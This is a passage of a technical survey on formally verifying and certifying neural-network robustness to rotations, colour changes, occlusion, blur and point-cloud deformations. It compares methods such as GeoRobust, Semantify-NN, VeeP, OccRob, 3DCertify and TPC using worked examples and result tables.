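Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced GeoRobust in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. It also needs only the network's outputs, but it adds no noise, so it examines the unsmoothed classifier. It searches for the transformation parameters that give the smallest margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The search evaluates the centre of the parameter box, cuts the box into thirds, and keeps dividing the pieces that look most likely to contain the minimum. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this took 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four.

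Wang and colleagues applied it to 18 ImageNet classifiers, combining rotation of up to 20°, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. They report verifying 58.2% of images for a transformer with 230 million parameters and about 31% for a ResNet-50.

"Verified" here means that an estimated lower bound on the margin is positive. GeoRobust takes the piece with the smallest margin so far and subtracts K̂ · s from the margin at its centre, where s is half the sum of the piece's side lengths and K̂ is the steepest slope between any two points it has compared. This estimate is a true lower bound if the minimum lies in that piece and the margin changes no faster than K̂ there, but the search establishes neither condition. K̂ can never exceed the true Lipschitz constant and may be much smaller. Suppose the margin is 1 at the middle of a one-parameter range and at the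 next two points the search tries, one-sixth and five-sixths of the way along. Then K̂ is 0 and the estimated bound is 1, even if the margin is negative somewhere between those points.

GeoRobust has a convergence theorem. After T rounds with n parameters, the smallest margin found is within K · (T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum, where K is the true Lipschitz constant. The theorem requires the network to be Lipschitz continuous. Wang and colleagues prove Lipschitz continuity only for the transformation and rely on earlier work for the network. Since K is unknown, a user cannot tell from the theorem when the search has gone far enough.

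GeoRobust is therefore better seen as a strong attack than as a sound verifier. Its verified rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 matched a fine grid search in all five tests, which suggests that it finds the worst case reliably. However, a grid search is not a proof, so GeoRobust's 74.8% for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° is not directly comparable to the 70.6% that TSS certified.

### Whether a small chance of error is acceptable

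Yang and colleagues call smoothing analyses "inherently unsound" because the analyses can label a region robust when it contains a failure. They say such analyses may be inadequate for uses such as driving. *LipNeXt* (2026) makes the same objection to error rates below 0.1%, arguing that security-critical applications need absolute guarantees and that higher confidence requires far more samples.

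Defenders of smoothing answer that formal verification is often not an option. Most formal verifiers work only on models much smaller than those used in practice, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). They also need the network's structure and weights, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes, which rules out models available only through a paid service. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing has so far scaled to larger models and achieved better certified accuracy than exact verification.

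Sampling error is probably the weakest objection to smoothing. When a vote is unanimous, the number of samples needed for a given bound on p_A grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, so going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a billion takes three times as many samples. Deterministic certificates can also be false if the code is wrong. Durand and colleagues had to correct a Lipschitz constant because an earlier program had left out one of its terms. Smoothing code has had bugs too, and Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues each thank others for finding one.

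Other gaps are larger than the sampling error. An E that holds for 97% or 75% of images fails for 3% or 25% of them, far more than one in a thousand, and a certificate against random angles does not cover the worst-case angle. These objections apply to DistSPT on ImageNet but not to TSS, whose bound on M is deterministic.

Running time is a more serious problem for a vehicle or a robot. The certificate applies to the vote, so the deployed system has to vote as well, which takes up to 10,000 runs of the network per image by Yang and colleagues' count, or up to 100,000 runs a second at ten images a second. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the runs can take place in parallel, but the hardware still has to perform them all. Recent work tries to reduce the computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter radii and confidence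 intervals for ordinary pixel smoothing, which both TSS and Fischer and colleagues' method use internally. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes computing certificates less often, but the resulting guarantee holds on average over inputs instead of for each one.

The covering argument in TSS needs a radius around each sampled image, but that radius need not come from a vote over random samples. A network built to have a small, known Lipschitz constant also provides one. *LipNeXt* scales such networks to billions of parameters. Combining them with TSS's bound on M would give a deterministic certificate for rotation, with no vote at run time, if the network's radius exceeds M at every sampled angle.

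## Semantify-NN: writing the perturbation as extra network layers

Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, puts extra layers in front of the classifier and uses ordinary verifiers. For a fixed image, these layers take the transformation parameters as input and compute the pixels of the transformed image, which then enter the classifier. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged and replaces the verifier with a vote.

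Let g(ε) be the result of transforming a fixed image with parameters ε, and let f be the classifier. The verifier analyzes the combined network f(g(ε)), whose input is one or two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands of pixels. A property such as "the label stays the same for every brightness offset up to 0.2" has the same form as a pixel-ball property, with an interval of offsets in place of the ball.

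For the one-row image (0, 1, 0, 0), shifted right by t between 0 and 1, the extra layer multiplies t by the weights (0, −1, 1, 0) and adds the biases (0, 1, 0, 0). The result is (0, 1 − t, t, 0). A verifier that uses linear bounds carries t through this layer, so the changes in the two middle pixels can again cancel. The weights and biases contain the image, so each test image needs its own layer. (Super-DeepG also takes the form of an extra first layer, but its layer computes bounds on the pixels.)

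If the layers compute the transformation exactly, a complete verifier can decide whether the original property holds, without relaxing the set of transformed images. ReLU layers can compute a transformation exactly only if it is piecewise linear.

### Brightness and contrast

Changing the contrast by α and the brightness by β turns a pixel x into y = (1 + α)x + β, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Before clipping, y is linear in α and β, because y = x·α + 1·β + x. For a fixed image, x is a known number, so it serves as both the weight on α and the bias.

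The clipping is a difference of two ReLUs:

clip(y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1).

If y is negative, both terms are 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is nonzero, so the result is y. Above 1, the result is y − (y − 1) = 1. For example, a pixel of 0.8 with 10% more contrast and 0.2 more brightness gives y = 0.88 + 0.2 = 1.08, and the layer returns 1.08 − 0.08 = 1.

Bound propagation loses precision only on pixels that start or stop clipping within the range. Suppose the contrast is fixed and β runs from 0 to 0.4. A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.3 + β and never clips, so its bounds are exact. A pixel of 0.8 reaches 1 at β = 0.2, where the second ReLU switches on to keep it there. Bound propagation uses the line ½β as the upper bound on that ReLU, which makes the pixel's lower bound 0.8 + ½β. This bound is exact at both ends of the range but 0.1 too low at β = 0.2.

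### Hue, saturation and lightness

Colour changes take more work because software stores colours as amounts of red, green and blue. Mohapatra and colleagues convert each pixel to hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how far it is from grey) and lightness. They vary one of these and convert back.

They measure hue h from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60° of the wheel. A pixel's red value is d·φ(h) + m, where d and m depend only on its saturation and lightness and therefore stay constant as the hue changes. The function φ equals 1 for hues from 0 to 1, falls to 0 at 2, stays there until 4, rises to 1 at 5 and stays there until 6. Four ReLUs reproduce it:

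φ(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

Green and blue follow the same pattern, shifted around the wheel. Pure red has h = 0, d = 1 and m = 0. Shifting its hue by 1.5, or 90°, gives red 0.5, green 1 and blue 0, a yellowish green.

Saturation needs only the clipping function, since each colour value moves in a straight line towards or away from grey. Lightness also needs a tent-shaped function that is 0 for black and white and 1 halfway between them. With l for the lightness, the tent is ReLU(2l) − 2·ReLU(2l − 1) + ReLU(2l − 2). (The ReLU formula printed in the paper gives one minus this value, which would turn every colour grey at medium lightness.)

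These layers are exact only when one colour property changes at a time. Changing hue and lightness together would multiply a function of one parameter by a function of the other, and the product is not piecewise linear.

To test the layers, Mohapatra and colleagues searched for the largest change that a verifier could prove safe for each of 200 test images. They chose target classes at random, so each bound rules out only one wrong label. The table gives the average bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with 6 layers of 2,048 units. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search made the network fail, also averaged over images.

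| Change | One pixel ball | Separate limit for each pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (0 to 6) | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The extra layers raised the hue bound from about 0.2° of the colour wheel to 21°, and splitting the range raised it to 58°. The attack succeeded at 87° on average, so the true limit lies between 58° and 87°. For saturation and lightness, the certified bounds are more than 90% of the attack's values, so a better verifier could improve them only a little.

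### Why rotation fits badly

Under a rotation by θ, each output pixel is a weighted sum of original pixels, and the weights depend on θ. Mohapatra and colleagues compute each weight from the distance between the original pixel and the point that the rotation moves to the output pixel, then divide by the sum of the weights. The formula contains sines, cosines, square roots and a division, so ReLU layers cannot reproduce it exactly.

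Semantify-NN instead treats each weight as a custom activation function of θ and bounds it with one line below and one above. Most verifiers based on linear bounds accept such functions. The lines fit poorly because an original pixel's weight is zero at most angles but rises as high as 1 within a narrow range, and an upper line over a range of angles has to stay at or above that peak. Bounding the weights separately also ignores the constraint that they sum to 1, which DeepG preserves by bounding each output pixel as a whole.

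On an MNIST network with 2 layers of 1,024 units, the extra layers alone certified rotations of only 0.627° on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 5 layers of 2,048 units, they certified 0.006°.

### One pass also certifies every blend

Some of this difficulty would remain even with perfect bounds on the pixels. Suppose a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, giving each neuron a single pair of bounding lines for the whole set. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the verifier has then also certified every image in the set's convex hull, which contains all pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of the images.

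The proof tracks the average of two images in the set through the network. In the first layer, each weighted sum for the average image lies halfway between the sums for the two originals, so it falls inside the interval that the verifier computed for that neuron. The neuron's bounding lines are valid across that interval, so they are valid for the average image. The same reasoning applies at each later layer. The verifier ends with a lower bound on the correct class's lead that is a linear function of the pixels. If this bound is positive for both originals, it is positive for their average, because a linear function of an average is the average of its values.

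In the paper's example, two differently rotated images of a 3 average to an image that looks like an 8. A perfect classifier would label that average an 8, so no single pass can certify both rotated images as a 3. This failure becomes more certain as the classifier gets better at telling a 3 from an 8.

The one-row image behaves similarly when the shift runs from 0 to 2. Blending the two extremes, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), equally gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which has two faint spots instead of one bright spot. No shift produces this image, and a network trained to count spots should label it differently. For shifts from 0 to 1, every blend of shifted images is also a shifted image, so the theorem adds nothing to prove. The same is true of brightness changes without clipping.

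### Explicit and implicit splitting

The remedy is to use different passes for different parts of the range. Mohapatra and colleagues call ordinary input splitting "explicit". Its running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, which was manageable for colour changes because a few pieces were enough. For rotation, splitting alone needed the roughly 40,000 pieces mentioned earlier because of the poor fit of the weight functions.

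Implicit splitting tightens the bounds on those functions without running a full pass on every piece. The verifier cuts the range into small pieces and computes each neuron's input interval on each piece separately. It then merges the intervals and draws one pair of bounding lines for all the pieces. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 0.2 on one piece and between −0.3 and 0.6 on another, the merged interval runs from −1 to 0.6. The verifier repeats this at each layer. The slow part of linear bound propagation is computing the coefficients that relate each layer's bounds to the input, and the pieces share these coefficients.

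Singh and colleagues used their 300 slivers for a similar purpose, but merged them into a box of constant pixel limits. Implicit splitting keeps a separate description of the pixels for each piece.

Because the pieces share their bounding lines, the verifier handles them in one pass and still has to certify every blend of their images. In a test on ten MNIST images, this requirement limited how much rotation the method could certify. With intervals of 1°, the average certified rotation was 0° without implicit pieces, 30.2° with 5 and 50.2° with 20. With intervals of 3°, 20 implicit pieces reached only 30°.

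The main rotation experiment therefore combined the two methods, splitting the rotation range explicitly into 0.5° intervals and each interval implicitly into 100 pieces. Certifying 46° this way takes more than 90 passes.

| Network | Extra layers only | 10 implicit pieces | Both kinds of splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.627° | 2.515° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
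| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171° | 0.652° | 43.33° | 48.00° |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 units | 0.041° | 0.206° | 31.53° | 33.43° |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.006° | 0.033° | 14.81° | 37.53° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

On the digits and traffic signs, the certified angle is close to the attack's. On CIFAR-10, it is less than half the attack's, so for a wide range of rotations neither method shows whether the network is safe.

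### Predicting the size of the next piece

If the range is split into equal pieces, they all have to be small enough for the hardest part, which wastes time on the easy parts. The usual alternative, branch and bound, starts with the whole range and halves any piece it can't verify, so it spends time on pieces that are far too large. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, propose VeeP, a tool that predicts how large the next piece should be.

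VeeP works outwards from the original image. Suppose it has already certified brightness offsets up to 0.05 and must choose a width δ for the next piece. From earlier pieces, it fits two formulas:

- speed, the width certified per second, is about a·δ·e^(−bδ), because wide pieces take disproportionately long;
- the lower bound on the correct class's lead is about p + q·e^(rδ), and a proof needs it to be positive.

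VeeP picks the width with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted lead. Without the positive-lead condition, the best width is 1/b. The fits need only about three data points. One of them, the lead at zero width, takes a single run of the network on the image at the current offset.

In the paper's example, VeeP certifies brightness increases of up to 0.2 for an ImageNet photograph. The first two pieces have preset widths of 0.0001 and 0.001. The fitted formulas then give a width of 0.0028 for the third. The verifier succeeds, and VeeP continues with updated formulas.

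A bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate, because a sound verifier checks every piece. If a piece fails, VeeP tries a narrower one, down to a width of 0.00001. If a piece of that width also fails, VeeP stops and assumes, without proof, that the network makes an error there.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also had to shrink the colour layers. The step that converts one hue per pixel back to three colour values needs about 7.6 billion weights for an ImageNet image, and more than 60 gigabytes of memory, if it is written as an ordinary fully connected layer. Nearly all the weights are zero because a pixel's colour depends only on its own hue, so a sparse layer that stores only the nonzero weights fits easily in memory.

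They then used each tool to try to certify every change up to the nearest failure that a grid search could find, which is the largest range possible. The table gives the share of that range each tool certified and the minutes it took, averaged over 50 images.

| Network and change | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional: brightness | 100%, 0.5 min | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 4.1 min |
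| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny: hue | 99%, 27.5 min | 62%, 59.1 min | 77%, 48.9 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny: brightness and contrast | 96%, 73.4 min | 49%, 144.6 min | 30%, 164.1 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny: hue | 78%, 40.6 min | 25%, 67.4 min | 37%, 68.1 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny: lightness | 93%, 64.8 min | 17%, 83.4 min | 52%, 71.4 min |

Most tests ran on one graphics processor with a limit of 90 minutes, but those combining brightness and contrast on CIFAR-10 used eight processors with a limit of three hours. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as using equal pieces. It took 1.2 times as long as an idealised method that is given the best width of each piece in advance, so better predictions could save little more time. The remaining time depends on the verifier and the number of parameters, of which VeeP supports at most two.

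### Occlusion

A sticker on a road sign hides part of the image. Mohapatra and colleagues tried every square patch at whole-pixel positions, which took under 1.3 seconds on average for each network. A real patch can also cover only part of a pixel. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) writes the patch as extra layers whose inputs include its position, which can be any real number.

The first two layers compute how far the patch covers each row and each column, from 0 to 1. The third combines them into a coverage for each pixel:

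s = ReLU(row coverage + column coverage − 1).

The fourth layer moves the pixel from its original value x towards the patch's colour c, giving x + s(c − x). For a patch of one fixed colour, the whole computation is piecewise linear in the position.

The paper's example is a 2×2 image with pixel values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black one-pixel patch at row 1, column 2 turns the 0.6 into 0. At row 1.5, the patch covers half of each right-hand pixel, leaving 0.3 and 0.36.

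Multiplying the row and column coverages would give the area covered, but a product is not piecewise linear. The ReLU formula never exceeds the product and can be lower. If the same patch sits exactly between all four pixels, it covers a quarter of each, but the formula gives ½ + ½ − 1 = 0 and the patch vanishes. With larger patches, the discrepancy affects only the corners.

Guo and colleagues gave the combined network to Marabou, a complete verifier that searches for an input that violates the property and, if there is none, proves it. Such a search can treat different parts of the range separately, so the convex-hull theorem does not limit it. However, it is slow, and the problem is NP-complete even for patches of a single colour. To speed it up, OccRob splits the range of positions. It also checks the most likely wrong labels first, so that it can stop early if the network violates the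 property. With patches of one colour, OccRob was up to about 30 times as fast as encoding the problem directly as logical constraints.

Guo and colleagues also tested patches in which every covered pixel can change independently by up to ε. On a small MNIST network with 600 ReLUs, OccRob proved 28 of 30 images robust to 2 × 2 patches with ε = 0.05, in about two minutes each. With 5 × 5 patches and ε = 0.4, it proved 8 robust and found failures for the other 22.

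These certificates are weaker than they appear for patches that fall between pixels. By definition, a partly covered pixel changes by its coverage times the colour change, but Marabou cannot multiply two varying quantities. Guo and colleagues write that their implementation uses ReLU(coverage + change − 1) instead. For a half-covered pixel and a change of 0.4, this gives 0 instead of 0.2, so the verifier does not check some of the images that the definition includes.

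### Blur and sharpening

Blur turns out to need the simplest layer of all. Software blurs an image with a kernel, a small grid of weights that sets how much each neighbour contributes to a pixel's new value. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the kernel change with a strength z, from no effect at z = 0 to the full effect at z = 1. For 3 × 3 motion blur along a 45° diagonal, the kernel is

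| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | z/3 |
| 0 | 1 − 2z/3 | 0 |
| z/3 | 0 | 0 |

Every kernel entry is linear in z, so every blurred pixel is too. A pixel of 0.9 whose two diagonal neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6 becomes 0.9 − 0.3z. One linear layer with z as its input therefore produces all the pixels exactly. Brückner and Lomuscio compute the layer's weights by applying a kernel of the z coefficients to the image, and its biases by applying a kernel of the constant terms.

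The transformed images lie on a straight line from the original to the fully blurred image, so their convex hull is the line itself. All the difficulty then comes from the classifier, and splitting a single parameter takes little compute. Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For strengths up to 0.2, they verified 44 to 47 of the images, depending on the kernel. The table gives the number verified for strengths up to 1.

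| Kernel size | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion blur, 0° | Motion blur, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| 5 × 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 |
| 7 × 7 | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every remaining image, so none stayed undecided. The total running times average about 75 to 300 seconds per image. An earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, lets each pixel range independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented it and could not verify any images, even with 3 × 3 kernels.

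Such a certificate covers a narrow set of images. At half strength, the 9 × 9 kernel blends the sharp image with a long blur. The result looks like a ghost image and differs from a shorter blur, so a proof for the 9 × 9 kernel does not cover 5 × 5 motion blur. Sharpening can also push pixels outside the normal range. A white pixel with four black neighbours would reach 2, and the layer that Brückner and Lomuscio describe does not clip it, though image software would.

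In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and colleagues widen the set of kernels by giving each kernel entry its own parameter. On 300 problems based on horizontal motion blur, this raised the number of counterexamples α,β-CROWN found from 73 to 120. It found 206 when every pixel could also change by up to 0.04. They conclude that verification with fixed kernels gives false confidence.

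That conclusion is partly right, since a network can fail on a blur that the fixed kernel leaves out. But when the kernel's entries vary separately, they no longer have to sum to 1, so the wider set also contains images brighter or darker than any blur would make them. Duong, Le and Nguyen acknowledge in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) that separate parameters can produce spurious counterexamples. In that paper, they keep a single parameter and extend the method to sound recordings and health data.

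Time-warping, one of the transformations, shifts each sample of a recording by its own multiple of z. A recording has one dimension, so the interpolation weight is max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is the distance between the source position and a sample. Since k is linear in z and |k| = ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), ReLU layers can reproduce the warp exactly, which they cannot do for a rotation. Existing verifiers solved 4,289 of 5,508 such problems (78%) within 60 seconds each.

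## 3DCertify: rotating and deforming point clouds

Rotating an image is difficult largely because software has to interpolate new values at the fixed positions of the pixel grid. A point cloud instead represents an object as an unordered set of points with coordinates (x, y, z), without a grid. Lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses, naturally produce data in this form. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss et al., 2021) presented 3DCertify, the first verifier to prove that a point-cloud network is robust to rotations and deformations.

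### PointNet and its max-pooling step

Lorenz and colleagues worked with PointNet, a network that later point-cloud models build on. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives its formula as

f(X) = ρ(max φ(x)),

where the maximum runs over all points x in the cloud X. The same small network φ turns each point into a list of features, 1,024 of them in the version that 3DCertify verifies. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points, and a second network ρ classifies the object from these 1,024 maxima. The order of the points makes no difference, because it does not affect a maximum.

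Max pooling is hard to bound when it covers many points. DeepPoly's upper bound on a maximum is a constant, the highest upper limit of any input, so it does not depend on the transformation parameters. Suppose one point's feature x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and another's, x₂, lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly bounds the maximum by 1. 3DCertify computes the convex hull of all possible combinations of x₁, x₂ and their maximum, and takes one of its sides, 0.25 + 0.75x₂, as the upper bound. This bound is 1 when x₂ = 1 and 0.25 when x₂ = 0.

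The time to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs. 3DCertify therefore splits the points into groups of up to ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then bounds the maximum of those maxima. For rotations of up to 3° either way, the new bound raised the certified rate from 51.1% to 66.7% on clouds of 256 points and from 28.1% to 37.1% on clouds of 1,024 points. (All of 3DCertify's rates for objects are shares of the correctly classified ones among 100 random test objects from ModelNet40, a dataset with 40 classes such as tables and airplanes.)

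*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) showed that the convex hull is unnecessary. Its method, MaxLin, computes an upper line directly from the two highest upper limits. In the example, it gives the same line, 0.25 + 0.75x₂. When each point of a 64-point cloud could move independently by a small amount, MaxLin raised the certified rate from 40.7% to 47.7% and cut the time per object from 96 to 37 seconds.

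### A line and a bounded remainder

Rotating a point by θ about the vertical axis moves it from (x, y, z) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z).

A rotated point can land anywhere, so it needs no interpolation or padding. Each new coordinate is a smooth function of θ, without the kinks that appear in a pixel's value as θ changes. Two rotations about the same axis also combine into a single rotation exactly, apart from rounding, which avoids the interpolation error that complicated randomized smoothing of images.

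3DCertify also handles three deformations. Shearing shifts each point sideways in proportion to its height z, twisting rotates it about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to z, and tapering scales its x and y coordinates by a factor that depends on z.

Because the coordinates are smooth, Lorenz and colleagues can replace DeepG's sampling and search with a first-order Taylor approximation. With t for the centre of the parameter range, each coordinate satisfies

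f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + ½(θ − t)² f″(ξ)

for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms form a line. The last term is the line's error, and interval arithmetic gives it a lower and an upper limit. Adding those limits to the line produces two parallel linear bounds.

Take the point (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and rotations of up to 2° either way, or 0.0349 radians. At θ = 0 the x-coordinate is 0.6 and its slope is −0.4, so the line is 0.6 − 0.4θ. The second derivative is −0.6 cos ξ + 0.4 sin ξ. On this range the cosine lies between 0.9993 and 1 and the sine between −0.035 and 0.035, so the second derivative lies between about −0.61 and −0.59. Multiplying by ½θ², which is at most 0.00061, puts the error between −0.00038 and 0. The new x-coordinate x′ therefore satisfies

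0.6 − 0.4θ − 0.00038 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.6 − 0.4θ.

The same steps bound the new y-coordinate between 0.4 + 0.6θ − 0.00026 and 0.4 + 0.6θ, and z stays at 0.5. Constant limits on x′ would have to be about 0.028 apart, more than 70 times the gap between the two lines that bound x′. With this slope, those lines could not be much closer together, since at −2° the true x′ is 0.00037 below the upper line.

The gap grows with the square of the range. In an example from Lorenz and colleagues, the point (1, 1, 1) is rotated by up to 90° in either direction. The limits on the error are −2.47 and 1.23, although the coordinate stays between −1.42 and 1.42. Wide ranges therefore need input splitting. Shearing is the exception because the coordinates are linear in its parameters, so the bounds are exact over any range.

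### Taylor bounds compared with DeepG

Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG to point clouds. The table compares the two kinds of bounds on clouds of 64 points. The times are for computing the bounds only.

| Transformation | Range | Certified, Taylor (%) | Certified, DeepG (%) | Taylor (ms) | DeepG (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about three axes | ±1° | 73.9 | 73.9 | 8.87 | 391 |
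| Shearing | ±0.03 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 0.07 | 228 |
| Tapering | ±0.1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 0.46 | 232 |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0.47 | 232 |
| Twisting | ±10° | 76.1 | 76.1 | 0.70 | 209 |
| Twisting | ±20° | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.64 | 211 |
| Twisting and rotation | ±20°, ±1° | 7.6 | 16.3 | 3.21 | 515 |
| Twisting, tapering and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 5.4 | 5.4 | 65.04 | 65,447 |

The Taylor bounds are up to several thousand times faster to compute than DeepG's and usually certify as many objects. The largest shortfall is for twisting combined with rotation, where DeepG's bounds certified more than twice as many. For shearing, the Taylor bounds are exact, so the failure to certify 29% of objects must be due to loose bounds inside the network or to real errors.

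Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the speed could allow instant certification in real-time applications, but the verifier still has to process the network. In another of their tests, that took 56 to 119 seconds per 64-point cloud, depending on the size of the max-pooling groups, so saving a fifth of a second on the bounds matters little. The saving becomes substantial only when several parameters vary together, as in the last row.

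For a cloud of 300,000 points, about the size of a real lidar scan, computing the Taylor bounds for a rotation took 0.1 seconds on one processor thread, while computing DeepG's bounds took 25 minutes on 16. But Lorenz and colleagues did not verify a network on clouds of that size. The largest clouds for which they certified rotations had 1,024 points.

### Certified rotations

For larger rotations, Lorenz and colleagues split the range into 2° pieces along each axis. They compared their bounds with interval bounds and with the implicit splitting of Mohapatra and colleagues, which they extended to three dimensions and ran with 15,625 pieces.

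| Axes | Range | Intervals (%) | Implicit splitting (%) | DeepG (%) | Taylor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ±20° | 70.7 | 84.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| One | ±60° | 54.3 | 80.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Two | ±5° | 6.5 | 10.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Two | ±10° | 3.3 | 4.3 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Three | ±2° | 1.1 | 1.1 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| Three | ±5° | 0.0 | 1.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The ±60° range covers a third of all possible orientations about the vertical axis. It is split into 60 pieces that each take a minute or more, so certifying one object takes at least an hour. The standard data preparation rotates each object by a random angle about this axis, which probably explains why even interval bounds certified more than half of the objects. The network isn't trained on such rotations about the other two axes, and covering those axes as well multiplies the number of pieces.

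3DCertify can also verify part segmentation, in which the network labels every point, for example as part of an airplane's wing. For rotations of up to 10° about one axis, it certified 95.6% of the correctly labelled points in 64-point clouds, compared with 46.5% for implicit splitting and 32.2% for intervals. With 1,024 points and rotations of up to 5°, it certified 95.5%. These rates are per point, so an object can still have a few points whose labels might change.

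### TPC: voting over transformed clouds

Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, applied randomized smoothing to the same transformations, with a sampling error of up to 0.1% per certificate.

For rotation about one axis, shearing and twisting, applying the transformation twice is equivalent to applying it once with the two parameters added together. The original smoothing formula therefore works without an allowance for interpolation. It uses 1,000 randomly transformed copies of the cloud. Rotations about different axes do not add up, since 10° about one axis followed by 10° about another at right angles makes a single rotation of about 14° rather than 20°. Tapering twice is not equivalent to a single tapering either.

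For these cases, TPC uses the covering method of TSS, with the noise added to the points' coordinates. The gaps between sampled transformations are easier to bound than for images, and no fine grid of extra samples is needed. If two taperings of an N-point cloud have parameters that differ by d, the resulting clouds are at most d√N/2 apart, because every point lies within a ball of radius 1. With 64 points and d = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.04.

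The closest comparison between TPC and 3DCertify uses the share of objects whose label provably stays the same. TPC's share includes misclassified objects, while 3DCertify's rates cover only correctly classified ones.

| Transformation | Range | 3DCertify (%) | TPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, one axis | ±20° | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| Rotation, one axis | ±60° | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| Rotation, one axis | ±180° | – | 95.2 |
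| Rotation, three axes | ±2° | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| Rotation, three axes | ±5° | 58.7 | 79.5 |
| Shearing | 0.03 | 70.7 | 98.6 |
| Twisting | ±20° | 23.9 | 100.0 |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 28.3 | 93.3 |

The results understate TPC's advantage for rotations about three axes, because its certificates cover every rotation of up to twice the listed angle about any axis. The two papers define shearing and tapering slightly differently, but this does not explain the gap. TPC certified 97.1% for shearing up to 0.1 and 91.2% for tapering up to 0.5, and these ranges include all the shearing and tapering that 3DCertify tested.

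Splitting better explains part of the gap. 3DCertify appears to have computed its rates for the three deformations without splitting the range. In the same tests, it certified only 8.7% for three-axis rotations of up to 1.5°, far below the 72.8% it reached for 2° with splitting. Twisting has one parameter, so splitting its range would take little computation, and 3DCertify already certified 76.1% on a range half as wide.

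Chu and colleagues prefer to measure the share of all objects that are both certified and correctly classified. They report 83.8% for TPC and 81.0% for 3DCertify on rotations of up to 60° about one axis. They calculated 3DCertify's figure by multiplying its published rate by a network accuracy of about 85%. However, the published percentages for 64-point clouds are all multiples of 1/92, which implies that the network classified 92 of the 100 test objects correctly and that 3DCertify certified 88 of those. TPC therefore has no clear advantage on that test, but this doesn't show that 3DCertify is better, because the objects and networks differ.

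TPC scales better to larger clouds and newer networks because it only has to run the network. For 1,024 points and rotations of up to 3°, TPC certified 90.5% of all objects, while 3DCertify without splitting certified 37.1% of the correctly classified ones. For twisting by up to 180°, TPC certified 86.2% of all objects on CurveNet, which is more complex than PointNet, and 64.3% on PointNet. 3DCertify could not handle the complete PointNet, which includes small networks called T-Nets that compute a matrix and multiply the points by it to align them. *3DVerifier* (2022) added linear bounds for that multiplication.

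### From moved points to a lidar scan

Both methods only move points already in the cloud, but when a real car turns, a lidar sees different parts of its surface. If the original scan shows only the car's rear, rotating its points by 60° still gives only the rear, whereas a real scan would include the side. The certificates describe a sensor turning in place more accurately, because the same surfaces stay visible, although the laser beams land on different spots.

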